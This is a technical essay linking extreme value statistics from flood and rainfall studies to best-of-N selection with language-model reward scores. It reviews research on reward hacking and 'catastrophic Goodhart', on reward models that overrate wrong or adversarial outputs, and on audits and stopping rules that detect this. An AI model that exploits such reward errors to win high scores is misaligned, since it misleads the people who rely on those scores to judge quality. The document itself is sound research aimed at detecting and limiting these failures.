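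The choice of threshold also changed a published economic result. In 2014 Bryan Kelly and Hao Jiang pooled the daily returns of all US stocks in each month, about 80,000 on average, and estimated one tail index per month from the top 5%. Stocks whose returns moved most closely with this index earned more than the rest, and the index helped predict the market. When Danielsson and colleagues replicated the study, the return gap between the most and least exposed fifths of stocks was 4.8 percentage points with the top 5%. With the top 0.5%, the gap fell to 3.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. The monthly index explained 7.2% of the variation in the next year's market return with the top 5%, 2.1% with the top 0.5% and almost none with the quantile rule.

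The original index used 5% of 80,000 returns, or 4,000, so it probably reflected ordinary bad days more than rare disasters. This weakens the case for interpreting it as a measure of tail risk, though it may still be useful as a predictor. A warning for best-of-N selection could likewise predict unreliable rewards without measuring the extreme tail, but extreme value theory would then give no reason to trust it.

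### One value per year

A hydrologist who wants to know how high a flood wall should be often has only a few decades of measurements. The usual approach is to take the largest daily value from each year, which gives a record of perhaps 20 to 100 annual maxima, and to fit the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(annual maximum ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

The location μ and the scale σ describe a typical year. The shape ξ, or extreme value index, largely determines how large the rare events are. With μ = 100 and σ = 10, the level that one year in 100 exceeds is 137 for ξ = −0.1, 146 for ξ = 0, 158 for ξ = 0.1 and 199 for ξ = 0.3.

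The shape ξ is also the hardest of the three parameters to estimate. *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) fits the distribution to sea levels along the US coast and reports a median standard error of 0.21 for ξ at tide gauges. In *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026), the median standard error of ξ was 4.7 times that of the location and 7 times that of the scale. The researchers removed about 6.7% of the stations as unstable or unrealistic because their estimates of ξ were 0.5 or more in absolute value.

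Estimating the shape parameter ξ from a short record can produce larger errors than fixing it at a guessed value. In *Robustness of estimators for flood statistics*, Fischer and colleagues (2015) simulated records of 30 values with μ = 100, σ = 10 and ξ = 0. With these parameters, the level exceeded on average once in 1,000 years is 169. When they fixed ξ at its true value of 0 and estimated the other two parameters by maximum likelihood, the typical error in this level was 10.7. When they also estimated ξ, the error rose to 77.3. Using L-moments, a fitting method based on weighted averages of the sorted data, reduced it to 35.5, which is still more than three times the error with ξ fixed.

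The comparison favours the fixed shape because that shape was correct, whereas no one knows the correct shape for a real river. But estimating the shape made the error seven times as large, so a fixed shape could be considerably wrong and still do better. Best-of-Tails involves the same choice between using one degree of caution for all prompts and relying on a noisy estimate for each.

### Keeping the shape within reason

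Martins and Stedinger (2000), in *Generalized maximum-likelihood generalized extreme-value quantile estimators for hydrologic data*, traced the poor results of maximum likelihood in small samples to absurd estimates of the shape parameter. *Generalized MLE per Martins and Stedinger*, a set of slides from the US atmospheric research organisation UCAR, points out that when ξ is below −1, the likelihood grows without limit as the fitted endpoint approaches the largest observation, a defect that generalised Pareto fits share.

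Martins and Stedinger therefore multiplied the likelihood by a prior for the shape. Their prior for annual floods, which *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* (2026) restates in terms of ξ, allows only values from −0.5 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.122. It is a beta distribution, with a density roughly proportional to

(0.5 + ξ)^8 · (0.5 − ξ)^5.

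A normal approximation shows how strongly the prior acts. If a record alone gives ξ = 0.40 with a standard error of 0.21, as at a typical tide gauge, the data get a weight of

0.122²/(0.122² + 0.21²) = 0.25.

The combined estimate is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30, or about 0.18, with a standard error of 0.11, and three-quarters of its weight comes from outside the record.

In tests by Martins and Stedinger, the method estimated flood levels substantially better than L-moments and ordinary moments when the true ξ was between 0 and 0.4. The prior helps because it is roughly right for floods. According to the slides, a different prior is needed when ξ is negative, and a fit that does not estimate the shape can do better still when the true ξ is close to 0.10.

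In the snow study, a beta prior reduced the uncertainty most at the stations with the shortest records. A narrow prior centered on the wrong value would reduce the stated uncertainty just as much, so the reduction is not evidence that the prior is correct.

*Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* runs its mortgage default model under four fixed flood scenarios with different shapes, instead of relying on one estimate, because short records leave the tail so uncertain.

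### Fifteen thousand rainfall records

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2013), in *The battle of extreme value distributions*, fitted the generalised extreme value distribution to annual maximum daily rainfall at 15,137 stations around the world. Their estimates of the shape parameter ξ ranged from −0.59 to 0.76, which suggests that some places have a firm upper limit on daily rainfall and others have extremely heavy tails. Sorting the stations by record length led to a different conclusion.

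| Years of record | Stations | Average ξ | Standard deviation of ξ | Share with ξ at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 1,161 | 0.077 | 0.141 | 28% |
| 61 to 70 | 3,972 | 0.089 | 0.124 | 22% |
| 81 to 90 | 1,134 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 15% |
| 101 to 110 | 1,132 | 0.110 | 0.096 | 12% |
| 121 or more | 480 | 0.116 | 0.088 | 9% |

Stations with long records might simply be in different climates. To exclude this, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis took the 5,049 records of at least 80 years and cut them into shorter pieces, from 10 to 115 years. The same trend appeared within these records. For pieces of L years, the estimates followed the curves

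average = 0.114 − 0.69·L^(−0.98) and standard deviation = 0.045 + 1.27·L^(−0.70).

As L grows, the average tail-index estimate approaches 0.114 and the standard deviation approaches 0.045. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis take this standard deviation as the real variation between stations. For ten-year pieces, the average is only 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so short records make rainfall look less dangerous on average and far more varied between stations than it is.

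At 50 years, the standard deviation between stations is 0.127. Real variation, with a standard deviation of 0.045, accounts for 0.045²/0.127², or one-eighth, of the variance, and sampling noise accounts for the rest. The value of 0.045 is extrapolated well beyond the longest pieces, but it is consistent with how the noise shrinks as records lengthen. Subtracting the real variance from the total leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.119 at 50 years and 0.084 at 100, and this is the √2 reduction expected when the sample doubles.

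Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis also simulated 15,137 records of the original lengths, with true shapes drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.114 and standard deviation 0.045. The estimates had a mean of 0.104 and a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.092 and 0.12 for the real stations. Small differences in true shape, plus estimation noise, therefore reproduce nearly all of the observed spread.

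Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis propose a correction for record length:

corrected ξ = 0.114 + (0.045/s)·(ξ̂ − m),

where m and s are the average and standard deviation expected for a record of that length. A 50-year record with an estimate of 0.30 gets a corrected value of 0.185. This formula gives the whole collection of stations the right spread, but it is not the best guess for a single station. If the true shapes and the noise are both roughly normal, the best guess uses the ratio of the variances, 1/8, instead of the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.35. It would be about 0.14.

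The positive average doesn't prove that rainfall has a power-law tail. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis calculated the exact distribution of the annual maximum for a typical station with 87 rainy days a year, using a distribution of daily rain whose maxima have a theoretical limit of ξ = 0. The best-fitting shape was 0.10. The maxima converge so slowly that even the maximum of ten million draws would not fit ξ = 0 well. For engineering, they recommend the shape that describes the annual maxima, whatever the theoretical limit.

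Serinaldi and Kilsby (2014) responded in *Rainfall extremes* with a study of rainfall above high thresholds. They also found that short records lead to systematic underestimates of extremes, and gave correction formulas for the generalised Pareto shape parameter that account for its uncertainty.

### Pooling by region

If most of the difference between stations is noise, averaging over similar stations should improve the estimates. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis divided the world into cells of 2.5 degrees of latitude by 5 degrees of longitude and averaged the shape estimates in each. Before the estimates were corrected for record length, 52 of the 534 cells with at least two stations had a negative average. After the correction, none did, and large neighbouring areas had similar values.

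Hydrologists have pooled records this way for decades. In the index-flood method, they divide each site's floods by a typical flood at that site and assume that the scaled floods at all sites in a region follow one distribution. Twenty sites with 30 years of records each provide 600 values for estimating the shape of that distribution, while each site's own record determines the size of its typical flood. A less rigid method, which US federal guidelines recommended in 1982, takes the mean and variance from the site's record and combines the site's skewness with a regional value.

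Regression goes further by predicting the shape from drainage area, channel slope and elevation. Martins and Stedinger (2002), in *Cross correlations among estimators of shape*, worked out a correction that such regressions need. A single storm can flood several neighbouring rivers, so their records are not independent. In simulations, if the annual floods at two sites have correlation r, the estimates of their shapes have a correlation of about

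f·r^d, with d between 2.4 and 3.1.

The factor f is the number of shared years divided by the geometric mean of the two record lengths. With identical record periods, r = 0.8 and d = 2.8, the shape estimates have a correlation of 0.54. Averaging twenty such sites reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. With r = 0.5, twenty sites are equivalent to about five independent ones.

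Pooling also depends on grouping the right sites. Along the US coast, the sea-level study found shapes of about 0.2 to 0.5 on the Gulf of Mexico and near zero or slightly negative north of Cape Hatteras. A single coast-wide average would understate the danger in the Gulf, so the study smooths the estimates over space, with nearby sites influencing each other most.

For rivers, the grouping is less obvious. *How extreme are flood peak distributions* (2024) describes earlier findings on flood tails as conflicting and examines record length and flow regime as possible reasons. Macdonald, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-tailed flood peak distributions*, found heavier tails in smaller catchments. In large catchments, more uneven rainfall went with lighter tails, but differences in how the ground produces runoff had no clear effect. *Climatic a priori information for the GEV distribution's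 shape parameter* sorts rivers into four classes by monthly flows and climate and gives each class its own prior. Its estimates of the 100-year flood differ significantly from those of Martins and Stedinger's original method.

### What carries over to reward scores

Fifty responses contain much less information about a tail than 50 years of rainfall records. Each annual maximum is the largest of 365 daily values, so a 50-year record draws on more than 18,000 days. The equivalent for a language model would be the highest scores from 50 runs of best-of-365 selection on the same prompt.

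But a researcher can generate 18,000 responses to a few hundred prompts and see how well estimates from the first 50 agree with the rest. Hydrologists can't generate new flood years, so they must wait for more data or search old archives to run such a test. *The data-driven extreme value distribution* (2026), for example, takes 10-year windows from long rainfall records and tries to predict the 100-year level. Extra responses are less useful when a user is waiting for an answer, because a precise tail estimate could easily take more compute than the selection it is meant to protect.

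Reward scores can also use the same N for every prompt, so differences in record length need not distort comparisons between prompts. Responses to different prompts are independent when the model writes them separately, so twenty prompts provide twenty independent estimates.

An engineer also has to extrapolate to a flood larger than any on record, whereas best-of-N selection chooses among responses that already have scores. A user with N = 50 therefore has little reason to care about a power law that appears only beyond one draw in a thousand. Much of the stable-law dispute was about that distant part of the tail.

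The greatest difficulty is that there is no agreed way to group prompts into regions. Hydrologists can group gauges because neighbouring gauges have similar weather and catchments have measurable areas and slopes. One could group prompts by subject, difficulty or length, but prompts on the same subject may not have the same tail shape. The flood prior doesn't carry over either, because it describes physical quantities in fixed units, whereas κ changes with the reward model, the assumed maximum and N.

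Strong pooling also makes unusual cases look ordinary. Suppose one rainfall station has a true ξ of 0.30, four standard deviations above the world average. With 50 years of data and a weight of one-eighth on its own record, its estimate would average about 0.14, close to that of an ordinary station. This error matters little for a map of typical rainfall, but a warning for best-of-N selection is meant to find the unusual prompts.

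## Whether a heavy score tail means an unreliable reward

The extreme value index of a prompt's scores describes the tail of the scores, not the tail of the reward model's errors. This would be true even if the estimate had no chance error or bias and the scale were not in doubt. What the score tail implies about the error tail depends on how the errors relate to true quality.

### Quality plus error

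Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. They study how the average V among responses with U above a threshold t changes as t rises. Raising t has much the same effect as raising N in best-of-N selection.

They call an error heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential. This definition covers every power law, but it also covers the log-normal distribution, which has ξ = 0. Two of their theorems assume that X and V are independent:

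- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average of V falls back to its ordinary level. Picking extreme proxy rewards is then no better than picking at random.
- If the error tail is as light as a normal distribution's and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

A heavy-tailed error can produce an extreme total on its own, so an extreme total is almost no evidence about V. With normal errors, each further unit of error is much less likely than the last, so an extreme total usually requires high quality too. If V and X are both normal with equal variance, true quality makes up half of an extreme total on average.

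Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their main concern is training, where developers penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model to limit the effect of reward errors. This penalty may fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. For example, if the reward follows the Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = x^(−2), raising the probability of values above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred increases the average from 2 to about 22, with a divergence of only 0.08. For a normal distribution, the same divergence can raise the average by at most 0.4 standard deviations. Best-of-N selection is less exposed to this failure because it cannot multiply any response's probability by more than N.

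### Three kinds of independent error

Gui and colleagues fill in the middle ground for bounded quality, such as answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the proxy reward adds an independent error with density p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response with score s is correct are

(odds for an average response) · p(s − 1)/p(s).

A wrong answer needs an error of s to reach this score, while a correct answer needs an error of only s − 1. The ratio measures how much rarer the larger error is. The table applies the formula to three error distributions of scale 1, assuming half of all responses are correct.

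| Error | Chance of being correct at s = 2 | At s = 5 | At s = 10 | Limit for extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Laplace (exponential on both sides) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 50% |

With normal errors, drawing more samples keeps helping, but more and more slowly. With Laplace errors, the benefit levels off. With Student's t errors, a score of 10 is worse evidence of quality than a score of 2, and the highest scores predict quality no better than chance.

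Even the exact tail index of the errors would not always identify the right row, because the index separates power laws from other distributions but does not always distinguish those other distributions from each other. Normal, Laplace and log-normal errors all have ξ = 0, yet selecting for extreme scores leads to the best answers with normal errors, a plateau in quality with Laplace errors and a return to average quality with log-normal errors.

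Gui and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating 20,000 sets of 512 responses for each combination of error distribution and reward-model accuracy. With Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell as N increased, at every level of accuracy. With 30 degrees of freedom (ξ = 0.03), quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A more accurate reward model only delayed the fall. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between proxy and true quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32.

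Knowing that the errors have a power-law tail would therefore help a user choose N. When answers are either right or wrong and half are right, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 for Student's t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these numbers. But the calculation requires knowing the tail of the errors, and the user sees only the scores.

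### Measured reward tails

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) and 16,000 short texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the chat model's texts were roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier and a Hill estimate of about 0.20. That estimate is weak evidence of a heavy tail because normal scores also produce positive Hill estimates.

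Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence it found scored only about 2.6 points above the average text and was extremely unlikely. A model that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of 13.35. Best-of-N selection would need about 1.7 million samples to reach that divergence.

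These 2024 measurements pooled texts that did not answer a common prompt. Best-of-N selection depends on the tail of scores for many responses to one prompt, which newer work comes closer to measuring. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* fitted a truncated normal distribution to the top 20% of scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition problem. Plots of observed against expected quantiles gave R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, but high values are easy to reach on such plots because both sets of quantiles are in ascending order. The fits for nine more partial solutions looked similar by eye. All eleven partial solutions came from one language model with a billion parameters, and one reward model scored them all.

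Yano and colleagues have much broader data, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. For competition mathematics problems answered by Pythia-12B, they fitted several distributions to the scores of correct and wrong answers separately. With the reward model RAMO, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on 47% of problems for correct answers but only 5% for wrong ones. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the shares were 45% and 23%, and allowing for skew raised them to 65% and 43%.

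Reward scores are often negatively skewed, which makes the upper tail the shorter one. On GSM8K, scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's wrong answers were negatively skewed under all six reward models that Yano and colleagues tested. Scores for Pythia-12B's wrong answers were slightly positively skewed under four of the six.

None of these studies found clear power-law tails in the scores of ordinary responses. If ξ is near zero for most prompts, it varies little between them, and even a perfect estimate of it would do little to distinguish them.

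A light score tail suggests a light error tail. The errors could still be heavy-tailed, but only if quality were also heavy-tailed in a way that cancelled them. Kwa and colleagues note this possibility but do not expect it in practice. A heavy score tail is harder to interpret.

### Identical scores with opposite meanings

Suppose that true quality and error are independent. If quality is normal and the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, then by the first theorem above, an extreme score gives no information about quality. If quality has the t distribution instead and the error is normal, almost all of an extreme score is true quality. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so no estimate from them can distinguish the two, even with unlimited samples. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

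A second difficulty is that best-of-N selection depends only on the ranks of the scores, as Gui and colleagues stress, whereas a change of scale such as squaring can alter the tail index. If u is the share of possible responses that a response outscores, one can replace its score with

(1 − u)^(−ξ)

for any positive ξ. The new scores keep their order and follow an exact power law with the chosen index. A reward model can thus have any positive tail index without becoming more or less reliable.

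Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in training, where the size of the reward matters. But by the same argument as above, squeezing the scores into a fixed range with an increasing function doesn't change which response best-of-N selects, unless it creates ties.

Researchers use a stretched upper tail in opposite ways. Best-of-Tails treats a large κ as a reason for caution, while the tail-guided search paper treats a high predicted maximum as a reason to spend more of the sampling budget. Its method generates several partial solutions, completes each one 20 to 65 times, and fits a normal tail to the top tenth of the rewards. It then spends the remaining budget on the partial solution with the highest predicted maximum. On 30 competition problems with a budget of 500, the total reward was 91.2, compared with 61.5 when the remaining budget went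 to the partial solution with the highest average reward. Each fit at this budget used about five values, so tail estimates from very small samples can help find high rewards. The researchers measured success by the reward itself and did not report whether the answers were correct. If high rewards are sometimes errors, the search also gets better at finding those errors.

### When the size of the error depends on quality

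The second theorem of Kwa and colleagues suggests that light-tailed errors are safe, but it assumes that the errors are independent of quality. They give a counterexample in which quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses (quality between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. The reward model is therefore right on average at every level of quality. But a score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from one whose quality is really that high. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the responses above it returns to zero.

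Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for normally distributed errors. If the error's standard deviation is largest at one quality level, extreme scores come almost entirely from responses at that level. If that level is the lowest, best-of-N selection eventually returns the worst responses as N grows.

They simulated this with quality spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. When errors were larger for better responses, quality was still rising at N = 512 at every level of reward-model accuracy. When errors were larger for worse responses, quality at the four lower accuracy levels peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 or 32 and then fell. The most accurate of these four reward models still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. The score tail has ξ = 0 in both versions, so even an exact tail index would be the same whether selection helps or harms.

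Yano and colleagues describe the process as a race between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. The highest of n normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

μ + σ·√(2 ln n).

If correct answers have the higher mean, they lead at first. If wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, their maximum grows faster and eventually overtakes. Setting the two maxima equal gives

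√(2 ln n*) = (difference in means)/(difference in standard deviations),

and solving for n* gives the stopping formula from the first section. With means one point apart and standard deviations 0.3 apart, the right-hand side is 3.33. Then ln n* is 5.56 and n* is about 259.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which the wrong answers catch up, and not as the exact best N. The difference can be large. Suppose half of the responses are correct, with scores that have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. Numerical integration gives the following accuracy for best-of-N selection:

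| N | 1 | 15 | 50 | 259 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 71% | 70% | 64% | 58% | 43% |

Accuracy peaks near N = 15, far below n*, and then falls so slowly that selection still beats a random draw at N = 1,000. A user who stopped at N = 259 would have lost 7 percentage points of accuracy and generated about 17 times as many responses as needed to reach the peak. Yano and colleagues report that n* matched the peaks in their own simulations, but it doesn't match the peak here.

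In the same example, a response with a score of 2 has a 72% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 42% at a score of 5 and to about 0.002% at 10. The tail index gives no warning of this drop because every distribution in the example is normal.

Real reward models often show this pattern. Yano and colleagues report averages for 18 combinations of a reward model, a problem set and a language model. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. On individual problems, both conditions held in 71% of cases.

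The condition determines only what happens as N grows without limit, and only for normal scores, so the 71% figure doesn't mean that best-of-N selection fails on that share of problems at practical sample sizes. Because wrong answers' scores on GSM8K are negatively skewed, much of their extra variance probably comes from very low scores, which never help a wrong answer win. Across all problems, accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192 with each of the four reward models for which Yano and colleagues give full figures.

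### Stopping without labels

The label-free stopping rule from the first section assumes that correct answers have the higher average score. This assumption is wrong on about 11% of problems, but most of these mistakes do no harm. The rule stops early only when the answers with the lower mean also have the larger spread. If wrong answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread, it never stops early, and the result is the same as with ordinary best-of-N selection. The rule does harm when correct answers have the lower mean and the larger spread, because they would win with more samples. This happened on 1.4% of problems. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the means reduces this to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of problems where the rule works as intended from 71% to 57%.

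The next table gives accuracy with and without the rule. Yano and colleagues used the correct answers to identify the problems where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | Reward-hacking problems, N = 32 | Same problems, N = 8,192 | N = 8,192 with the rule | All problems, N = 8,192 | N = 8,192 with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
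| Skywork, 4 billion | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 34.3% | 35.0% |

On the reward-hacking problems, the rule recovered between 29% and 45% of the accuracy lost since N = 32. Stopping at 32 every time would have recovered all of it but lowered accuracy on the full set by several points. The rule's clearest benefit is reduced computation. With a budget of 8,192 samples, it used 21% to 32% fewer with almost no loss in overall accuracy.

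The rule does little for users who can generate only a few dozen responses. It never stops before 32 responses, and at N = 64 it changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in either group. It also shows that scores outside the tail can be informative, because it looks for two clusters in the whole set of scores and compares their spreads, whereas a Hill estimate discards scores below the threshold.

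### Where selection failed

Gui and colleagues looked for failures in real responses. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it. One of these 16 conditions showed a clear failure. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the competition answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256.

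This failure may have occurred because removing the question changed the format, leaving the answer in the position of the user's message. When the researchers put a placeholder in the question's position, the reward model again received a normal exchange between a user and an assistant, and the failure disappeared even though the question was still missing.

The six pairings with bad top scores mentioned in the first section come from the public data, which cover 13 reward models and five tasks. All six involve programming problems from a set called MBPP+. Eurus-RM-7B improved accuracy up to N = 2, but with Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, any selection lowered accuracy. Choosing the best of 32 responses with these three models lowered it by 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 percentage points, respectively, compared with a random response.

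The wrong programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more often had valid syntax and a description of the function. These reward models may have scored careful presentation as if it were correctness, though the comparison can't prove this. Such an error need not produce extreme scores, because a wrong program is selected even if it scores only slightly above the correct ones.

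Failure also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Programs in Eurus's top eighth of scores were 13 percentage points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models with bad top scores also helped with some language models and hurt with others. A developer therefore can't measure a reward model's error tail once and reuse the result for every language model.

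### An audit with labels

Because the scores alone cannot show whether the top is trustworthy, Gui and colleagues propose checking it with labels before deployment. Their audit works on 32 responses to each of several hundred prompts with known answers:

1. Divide the prompts into two halves.
2. In the first half, subtract the average accuracy of all 32 responses from that of the top four.
3. If the difference is negative, find the N between 1 and 32 that gives the highest accuracy and use it as a cap. Otherwise, keep N = 32.
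4. Measure the effect of the cap on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

Across all 65 pairings of task and reward model, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points. In the six pairings with bad top scores, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points, about the same gain as well-tuned soft best-of-N selection. The audit uses only ranks, so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it.

The cap clearly helped in nine of the 130 trials (two per pairing). Eight of the nine involved the programming problems, and one involved GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Gui and colleagues tested how well three measures predicted these nine cases. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a case where the cap helped gets a higher warning value than one where it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

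| Measure | Needs labels? | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top four responses relative to average | Yes | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Share of response pairs in the wrong order | Yes | 0.97 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Spread of the top scores | No | 0.36 | 0.13 to 0.59 |

The spread of the top scores did no better than guessing, and a wide spread was, if anything, a slightly good sign. This is the most direct evidence so far on score tails as a warning, but it doesn't test κ, because it used a spread rather than a tail index and compared whole tasks rather than prompts. It also included only nine positive cases. A score tail could fail to identify bad reward models and still help identify the prompts where a fairly good one goes wrong.

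Simple ranking accuracy predicted failure about as well as the measure of the top four responses. In these data, the reward models with unreliable top scores mostly ranked responses poorly overall. A developer with labels may therefore not need a measure of the tail to find these models.

The audit sets one cap for a whole task, so it can't adapt to individual prompts. Its results also don't extend to values of N larger than those it tested. For example, if one response in 10,000 triggers a severe scoring error, such a response appears in 0.3% of batches of 32 but in 63% of batches of 10,000.

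### When the score tail is informative

Heavy and light score tails can each go with trustworthy or untrustworthy top scores. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Score tail | Top scores trustworthy | Top scores untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Programs scored by measured speed, where a few are hundreds of times faster and timing errors are small | Right-or-wrong answers scored with Student's t errors that are equally common for both |
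| Light | Right-or-wrong answers scored with normal errors of equal size for both | Right-or-wrong answers scored with normal errors that are larger for wrong answers |

A user who knows something about quality can rule out some of these combinations. If answers are either right or wrong, true quality has no tail, so a power law in the raw scores must come from the errors. This removes the ambiguity of the swapped distributions. If the errors are also independent of correctness, then as N grows, the top-scoring answer is eventually no more likely to be right than an average one. A heavy score tail is therefore a much better warning for school mathematics than for program speed, where quality may also have a heavy tail.

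Even when answers are simply right or wrong, the heavy tail might come from the correct ones, and overrating a correct answer doesn't reduce accuracy. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N selection can keep improving despite a heavy overall tail if correct answers dominate the highest scores.

The tail can also reveal isolated scoring faults. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a string of characters that raises its score far above any normal value. A batch of 50 has about a 5% chance of including such a response, which best-of-N selection would then return. In an earlier example with four tail values, raising the top score from 4 to 40 increased the Hill estimate from 0.15 to 0.73. A jump this large is noticeable in a very small sample, even without an accurate estimate of ξ. A simple outlier test would probably detect these faults equally well.

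These arguments concern unbounded raw scores and apply poorly to κ. Best-of-Tails uses bounded rewards, which cannot have a power-law tail, and κ can be large simply because many responses score close to the maximum. Best-of-Tails avoided reward hacking in its own experiments but did not test whether top scores were less trustworthy for prompts with a large κ.

Reward models can fail without giving any extreme scores, so a light tail is weaker evidence of safety than a heavy tail is of danger. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling-7B-alpha's scores for chat texts were close to normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. But in the programming data of Gui and colleagues, the program that the same model scored highest out of 32 was correct less often than one picked at random.

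## Pooling estimates across prompts and testing the warning

A system that answers many prompts can pool their tail-index estimates to make each one less noisy without drawing more samples. Only an experiment with known answers can show whether the improved estimates identify prompts where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage replaces a noisy estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and the average for similar cases, as hydrologists do when they pool flood records by region. For κ it is easiest to work with logarithms. Under an exact power law, chance multiplies κ by a random factor whose distribution depends only on K. The variance of this factor's logarithm is the trigamma function of K:

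ψ₁(K) = π²/6 − [1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(K − 1)²].

At K = 7 this is about 0.154. If the true values of ln κ vary between prompts with a standard deviation of τ, the estimates have a variance of τ² + 0.154. The share of the observed variation that is real is therefore

τ²/(τ² + 0.154).

With τ = 0.3, about two-thirds of prompts have a κ within a factor of 1.35 of the typical value, and the real share is 0.09/0.244, or 37%. With τ = 0.5, the factor is 1.65 and the share is 0.25/0.404, or 62%. The last column below is for prompts whose κ varies more, with two-thirds of them within a factor of two of the typical value.

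| N | K | Chance variance of ln κ | Real share, τ = 0.3 | Real share, τ = 0.5 | Real share, τ = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 0.221 | 29% | 53% | 68% |
| 50 | 7 | 0.154 | 37% | 62% | 76% |
| 64 | 8 | 0.133 | 40% | 65% | 78% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 0.032 | 74% | 89% | 94% |

The real share is also the weight that a prompt's own estimate should get:

new ln κ = group average + share × (estimated ln κ − group average).

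Suppose κ is typically 0.3 and one prompt has an estimate of 0.9. The new estimate is 0.45 with a share of 37% and 0.59 with a share of 62%.

At K = 7 and τ = 0.3, the typical error in ln κ is 0.39 for the raw estimate and 0.24 after shrinkage. Giving every prompt the average κ leads to an error of 0.30, smaller than the raw estimate's. Raw estimates from seven tail values are more accurate than a single common value only if τ is above 0.39.

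To find τ, one subtracts the chance variance from the observed variance across prompts. This takes many prompts. If τ is 0.3, an estimate from 500 prompts places it between about 0.24 and 0.35, but with 20 prompts it is hard to distinguish from zero.

Shrinking the estimates toward one overall average has a limited effect on Best-of-Tails. It pulls them all inwards by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. With the pivot at the median, every α moves closer to 1.5 but none crosses it. Shrinkage therefore reduces the harm from a wrong classification but not its likelihood. Only separate averages for different kinds of prompt can change which prompts look heavy-tailed.

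### A badly chosen group

Separate averages can also cause errors. Suppose the pivot is 0.3 and a prompt has a true κ of 0.6, so the correct α is 1.67. Someone places it in a group whose typical κ is 0.15 and gives its own estimate a weight of 37%. Even if that estimate is exactly right, shrinkage produces a κ of 0.25 and an α of 1.46. At K = 7, the prompt ends up on the wrong side of the pivot in about 94% of batches, compared with 6.5% without shrinkage.

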